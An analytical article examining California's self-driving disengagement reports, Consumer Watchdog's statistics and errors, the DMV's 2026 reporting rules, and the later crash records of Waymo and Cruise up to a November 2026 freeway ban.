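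Bigelow's article also included the companies' comments alongside Simpson's criticism. Waymo said disengagements gave it useful feedback. Only Cruise commented on readiness, and it used the same measure Simpson did.

Michael Ramsey of the research firm Gartner was more moderate, saying that without other metrics, the reports offered an interesting look at the companies' effort and general progress. This seems about right for the period, because no other state required comparable figures. Vogt promised better data, including a statistically sound comparison with human drivers in the same environment, but only once Cruise's vehicles were ready for deployment. The public could not have used that data to judge whether Cruise was right to think they were ready.

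### The end of the reports in 2026

The DMV's formal proposal of April 2025 still included disengagement reports, but the department removed them from the revised text it published that December, after written comments and a public hearing. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025) attributed the change to "stakeholders" who wanted to avoid burdensome reports of routine takeovers. The department was more specific in its final statement of reasons, where it cited "many industry comments" and said the industry was "collectively opposed" to expanding disengagement reporting. The state adopted the new rules on April 28, 2026.

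The companies had argued that disengagements were less closely connected to safety than system failures or stranded vehicles, because drivers often took over for routine or discretionary reasons. The DMV agreed and wrote that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Elsewhere in the same document, it said only that it no longer considered disengagements "the most meaningful metric" of safety performance, a much milder criticism.

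The DMV also misdescribed its own rule. It said companies had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The legal definition, which the California State Assembly repeated in its hearing paper, excluded routine takeovers. The DMV's description was closer to what some companies did, since they reported planned tests and vaguely described precautionary takeovers. But the department could have fixed that by enforcing the existing definition.

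The new system failure reports cover less than the old legal definition of a disengagement. A company reports a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that prevented the system from driving reliably. Suppose a car with no broken parts starts to turn in front of oncoming traffic and its driver stops it. Under the old rule, that was a disengagement. Under the new one, the DMV may well expect a report, since it lists software issues among the possible causes, but a company might argue that nothing had malfunctioned.

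Companies now have to report:

- system failures, with the time, location and cause of each;
- immobilizations, in which a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, either on the spot or remotely;
- hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, if the vehicle slows by 3 meters per second or more while decelerating at over 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second;
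- miles traveled;
- crashes, in the format the federal government uses, even if it drops its own requirement.

All of these except hard braking apply to deployed vehicles as well as test vehicles, according to the Assembly's paper. The DMV said in December 2025 that companies would report monthly for testing and quarterly for deployment. It gave them 120 days after the rules took effect to prepare for most of the new reports. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, welcomed the end of disengagement reporting in its comments on the December text but still raised the overall increase in reporting as an issue.

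Crash reports under every permit meet part of Consumer Watchdog's 2019 request, and the immobilization reports address its 2023 complaint about blocked streets. But the new list doesn't include disengagement reports, video or lidar records from deployed cars.

The rules also restore something like the year of testing that Consumer Watchdog accused the DMV of dropping in 2017. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that makers of ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to deploy. The application must include the company's system failures from the previous year.

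## What the figures and the later record show

Consumer Watchdog published the totals behind its rates, so simple arithmetic settles part of this dispute. The rest depends on what happened once the cars ran without a driver.

### The 14-mile average

The division behind Consumer Watchdog's average of 14 miles per disengagement in 2018 is correct. But Uber and Apple accounted for 139,934 of the 145,402 disengagements, or 96%, and for only 112,923 of the 2.04 million miles, or 5.5%. Without them the average is 25 times higher:

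1,927,077 miles ÷ 5,468 disengagements = 352 miles per disengagement

The new average hardly describes any company's cars better. Waymo and Cruise drove 88% of the remaining miles and had 3% of the remaining disengagements, so the other 24 companies together averaged far fewer than 352 miles per disengagement. The table uses Consumer Watchdog's own figures.

| Companies | Self-driving miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
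|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 28 | 2,040,000 | 145,402 | 14 |
| Uber and Apple | 112,923 | 139,934 | 0.8 |
| The other 26 | 1,927,077 | 5,468 | 352 |
| Waymo and Cruise | 1,697,621 | 162 | 10,479 |
| The remaining 24 | 229,456 | 5,306 | 43 |

The pooled average depends heavily on which companies report, as a comparison with the year before shows. Consumer Watchdog's release on the 2017 reports listed 12 companies that had tested on public roads. Together they drove about 507,000 miles with 2,304 disengagements, or one every 220 miles. By this measure, self-driving technology became about 16 times worse in 2018, even though Waymo's miles per disengagement roughly doubled and Cruise's quadrupled. Uber and Apple, which were included in the 2018 figures, did not have to report for 2017.

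Uber's figures are an especially poor guide to the state of the technology in 2018. The company stopped testing in late March, after the fatal crash in Tempe, and said that many of its disengagements were precautionary, according to Techwire's *Autopilot vehicle safety improving but hiccups remain*.

Still, dropping the two worst performers after seeing their results skews the outcome. Uber and Apple were testing on public roads, so the 14-mile figure is the right measure of how much human intervention all this testing required. But it doesn't show whether any company was ready, which is what Scow used it to judge.

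Problems in the filings also affect both averages, since companies counted takeovers differently and some first reports covered more than a year. For Apple, Consumer Watchdog's figures work out to 811 disengagements per thousand miles, while Automotive Fleet gave 872. That difference is too small to justify the pooled average or undermine the recalculation.

### Crashes per mile

Consumer Watchdog reported in both of its 2019 releases that collisions had risen from 29 in 2017 to 75 in 2018. In the first, it also mentioned that testing had grown from 500,000 miles to more than 2 million, but it did not calculate a collision rate. The rate fell from 5.8 to 3.7 collisions per 100,000 miles, a drop of more than a third.

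That drop is probably exaggerated. The 30 companies that did not yet have to file disengagement reports for 2017 still had to report their crashes, so their crashes could count in 2017 while their miles went into the following year's total. The crash reports also covered the calendar year, while the mileage ran from December to November, and the reports included crashes that happened while a person was driving. If the true rate had been the same in both years, 2018 should have had about 83 of the 104 crashes instead of 75, and a gap that size could arise by chance roughly one time in 20.

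Cruise filed a full report for both years, which removes the largest of these problems. It had 22 crashes in 131,675 miles in 2017, or one every 5,985 miles, and 36 in 447,621 miles in 2018, or one every 12,434 miles. People in San Francisco were exposed to more crashes in total, but the increase was no evidence that the cars were getting worse, because the crash rate halved.

Crashes and disengagements also didn't move together. Google had nine crashes in 2015, about one every 47,000 miles, and 13 in 2016, about one every 49,000. Its disengagement rate fell by three-quarters over the same two reports. The next year the disengagement rate barely changed, but crashes fell to three, or one every 118,000 miles. These counts are small and the periods don't match exactly, so they can't rule out a connection, but they show that a company could cut its disengagements that sharply without any visible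 effect on its crashes.

Part of the explanation is that many crashes involve somebody else's driving. Of the crashes that companies reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, 58% were rear-end collisions, according to an analysis in the journal *Accident Analysis & Prevention* that the California State Assembly cites. A test driver can do little about a car approaching from behind. But a self-driving car can also contribute to a rear-end collision by braking for no good reason. Federal regulators investigated Cruise for this in 2023 and closed the case the next year, after the company recalled its software.

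### Mistakes in the releases

Consumer Watchdog made at least three errors in reporting the figures, and they did not all favor its argument.

The first version of Consumer Watchdog's *Latest California Autonomous Vehicle “Disengagement Reports” Show Robot Cars Not Safe* (2018) gave Waymo's rate as one takeover every 5,506 miles and wrongly called this "slightly worse" than the previous year's 5,127. The correct figure was 5,596, but even the mistyped one was an improvement, since more miles between takeovers is better. The version on the group's own website has the correct figure and the words "slightly better", with no note of the change. Simpson's quotation stayed the same, which is reasonable because his conclusion did not depend on whether Waymo had gained or lost a few hundred miles.

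The group was more open in 2019, when it added a note to its first release saying that an earlier version had misstated the rate for Mercedes-Benz. The corrected figure, one takeover every 1.46 miles, agrees with the 1,194 disengagements and 1,749 miles listed beside it.

The largest error favored Waymo and went uncorrected. Both 2019 releases said that Waymo's test drivers had taken control 76 times, or once every 16,447 miles (1.25 million miles divided by 76). On the day the DMV published the reports, Waymo gave its rate as one disengagement every 11,017 miles, and Techwire's article on the state's reports gives the count as 114. Consumer Watchdog had therefore missed a third of the disengagements and overstated the industry leader's miles per disengagement by about 50%.

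With the right count, Waymo's rate doubled in 2018 instead of tripling, and its improvement since Google's first report was about ninefold instead of thirteenfold. The 14-mile average hardly changes, because 38 disengagements are a tiny share of the 145,402 total. An advocacy group trying to distort the record would not have exaggerated Waymo's progress, so carelessness seems the most likely explanation. The mistake is still a good reason to check the group's other figures before repeating them.

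### What would have happened without the driver

Waymo's simulations of what its cars would have done if the driver had not taken over are a better guide than the number of takeovers. The company ran these simulations for its first report, when it was still part of Google, and used the term "simulated contact" for any replay that ended with the car touching something.

It found 13 of these among the 341 disengagements in that report, compared with nine among 124 for 2016, according to Harris. The share rose from about one in 26 to one in 14. On these figures, the companies were right that most takeovers did not prevent a crash. The share rose because Google eliminated harmless disengagements faster than dangerous ones, although the dangerous ones also became rarer, from one every 33,000 miles to one every 71,000.

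Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, discussed the first report in 4brad's *Google releases detailed intervention rates*. He pointed out that simulated contacts had become less frequent during the period, while drivers were taking over for safety more often, with 29 of the 69 takeovers in the last five months. Anyone following only the takeovers would have thought the cars were getting more dangerous.

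In Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), Templeton gave rough averages for American drivers: a minor "ding" every 100,000 miles, a crash reported to the police every 500,000 and a death every 80 million. At one contact every 71,000 miles, Waymo's 2016 cars would have hit things somewhat more often than human drivers do if nobody had stopped them. Those contacts would have been in addition to the 13 crashes the cars had that year with drivers on board, since none of the disengagements in the 2016 filings ended in a crash.

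The comparison is loose because Waymo ran the simulations on its own cars, a contact could be anything from a scrape to a serious crash, and the 13 actual crashes include some in which another driver was at fault. But the simulations support Consumer Watchdog's conclusion for 2016 much better than the raw count of 124 does. Waymo had the best record in the state, and the simulations suggest that even its cars were not yet as good as an ordinary driver.

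By 2018 the answer was less clear, though Waymo could have settled it by publishing its rate of necessary interventions. Templeton complained that the company had not done so for a long time, and he thought the rate was much better than one every 11,000 miles. If the same share of takeovers would have ended in contact as in 2016, the 2018 rate works out to about one contact every 152,000 miles, which is better than Templeton's figure for human dings. This is only illustrative, because the share had already nearly doubled once and may have changed again.

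Templeton also thought that disengagements initiated by the software were quite often not safety incidents. A program full of diagnostic checks will stop for minor anomalies, and in testing it makes sense to hand over whenever one appears. But such a stop can cause a crash if nobody takes over, as happened later, in October 2021, when a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Federal investigators found that a tiny rounding error, harmless in itself, had caused the system to register a mismatch in its location data and shut itself down. The car struck the sign within 2.5 seconds. The DMV pulled the company's permit and later let it test again only with a safety driver. If an alert driver had been at the wheel, the same fault would probably have been reported as a disengagement and could easily have been dismissed as a false alarm.

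### Waymo and Cruise after 2020

The companies' claim that disengagement rates could not predict real-world performance was testable, because two of them later ran large driverless fleets. In the reports for 2020, Waymo had 21 disengagements in 628,839 miles and Cruise had 27 in 770,049, or one every 29,945 and 28,520 miles respectively, according to Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. One more disengagement at Waymo would have almost closed the gap. Cruise reported none in the last three months of the year. The California DMV (2021) gave both companies deployment permits on September 30, 2021.

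Their later records differed sharply. In August 2023, after Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire truck, the company agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet. On October 2, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits that month, after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and General Motors eventually stopped funding it.

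Cruise was a major operator at the time. It drove 63% of all the driverless test miles in California in the year to November 2023, against Waymo's 36%, according to Roy, in *Driverless Cars Covered 5x More Test Miles in California in 2023*. Its disengagement rate had not set it apart from Waymo. The rate measured how often test drivers stepped in during ordinary driving, not how a car would behave after hitting someone or how candid its maker would be with regulators.

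The crash also supports Consumer Watchdog's demand for a driver. A person in the driver's seat would very probably have known that someone was under the car and kept it still. This was only one crash, and a human driver caused the initial collision, but the group had been warning about this kind of failure since 2016.

Waymo's record is much better and much longer. It drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than half of them with passengers. The most useful independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by auto insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years.

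The comparison was difficult mainly because companies must report even trivial crashes to the federal government, while people often don't report theirs to anyone. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They put 22% of 736 crashes in this category, according to Carrier Management (2026). Waymo had 89 of these. Of those, 64 happened with no driver, over about 50 million miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reported the driverless rate as 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, in data from July 2021 to December 2024. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, and Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often.

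The advantage varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). It was therefore smallest in the city where Consumer Watchdog opposed Waymo's expansion in 2023. Even there, the result was the opposite of the one in the national comparison the group cited at the time.

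The study's judgments about police reporting are subjective and rest on the companies' own descriptions. Its figures for human drivers include only crashes that police recorded, which probably makes people look safer than they are. Fifty million miles is also too few to say much about deaths, since on Templeton's average human drivers would have had fewer than one in that distance. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer "on a limited scale".

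Teoh and colleagues counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles but could not calculate a crash rate for the company, because only Waymo's mileage was available. The study therefore doesn't show whether Waymo and Cruise, which had nearly equal disengagement rates, went on to have similar crash rates.

The later record shows that a car that still needs takeovers in testing can be safe with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's test cars had one disengagement every 29,945 miles in 2020, and its driverless cars later had a police-reportable crash about every 780,000 miles. In 2025 its test cars did worse than in 2020, with one disengagement every 19,234 miles, while its driverless service was carrying more than a million passengers a month. The tests and the service differed in place, purpose and software, as the companies had been saying, so a disengagement every 20,000 or 30,000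 miles in testing did not prove that a car needed a driver.

But this evidence covers cars from 2021 to 2024. It can't show that Waymo's or the other companies' cars were safe without a driver in 2016, and Waymo's own simulations at the time suggested that its cars were not. Consumer Watchdog could be right about the cars it described even though Waymo's later cars did well.

### The freeway order of November 2026

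Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025, almost a year after the IIHS data ends. On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred its driverless cars from all California freeways. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman said in a statement to KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept driving into construction zones where people were working.

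Two incidents prompted the order, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over the same problem with construction zones and issued a recall. Its federal filing described more than a dozen such incursions. Waymo resumed the rides later in the year, but evidently had not fixed the problem.

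Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, so a crash rate would miss it. A disengagement rate would miss it too, because there was no test driver to take over. The incident was still serious, because a car that enters a work zone can kill someone the next time, and Waymo had already tried once to correct the problem.

The order covers Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo responded by also suspending freeway rides in its other markets. It planned to keep testing on freeways with a "trained autonomous specialist" in the car, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The DMV has, for now, restored on California's freeways the human driver that Consumer Watchdog wanted on every road. The DMV could do this without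 shutting down the whole service because the April 2026 rules let it restrict a company by type of road. Before that, it could only suspend or revoke the permit.

To lift the restriction, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Construction had caused some disengagements since Google's first report, but so few that they barely affected the company's rate.
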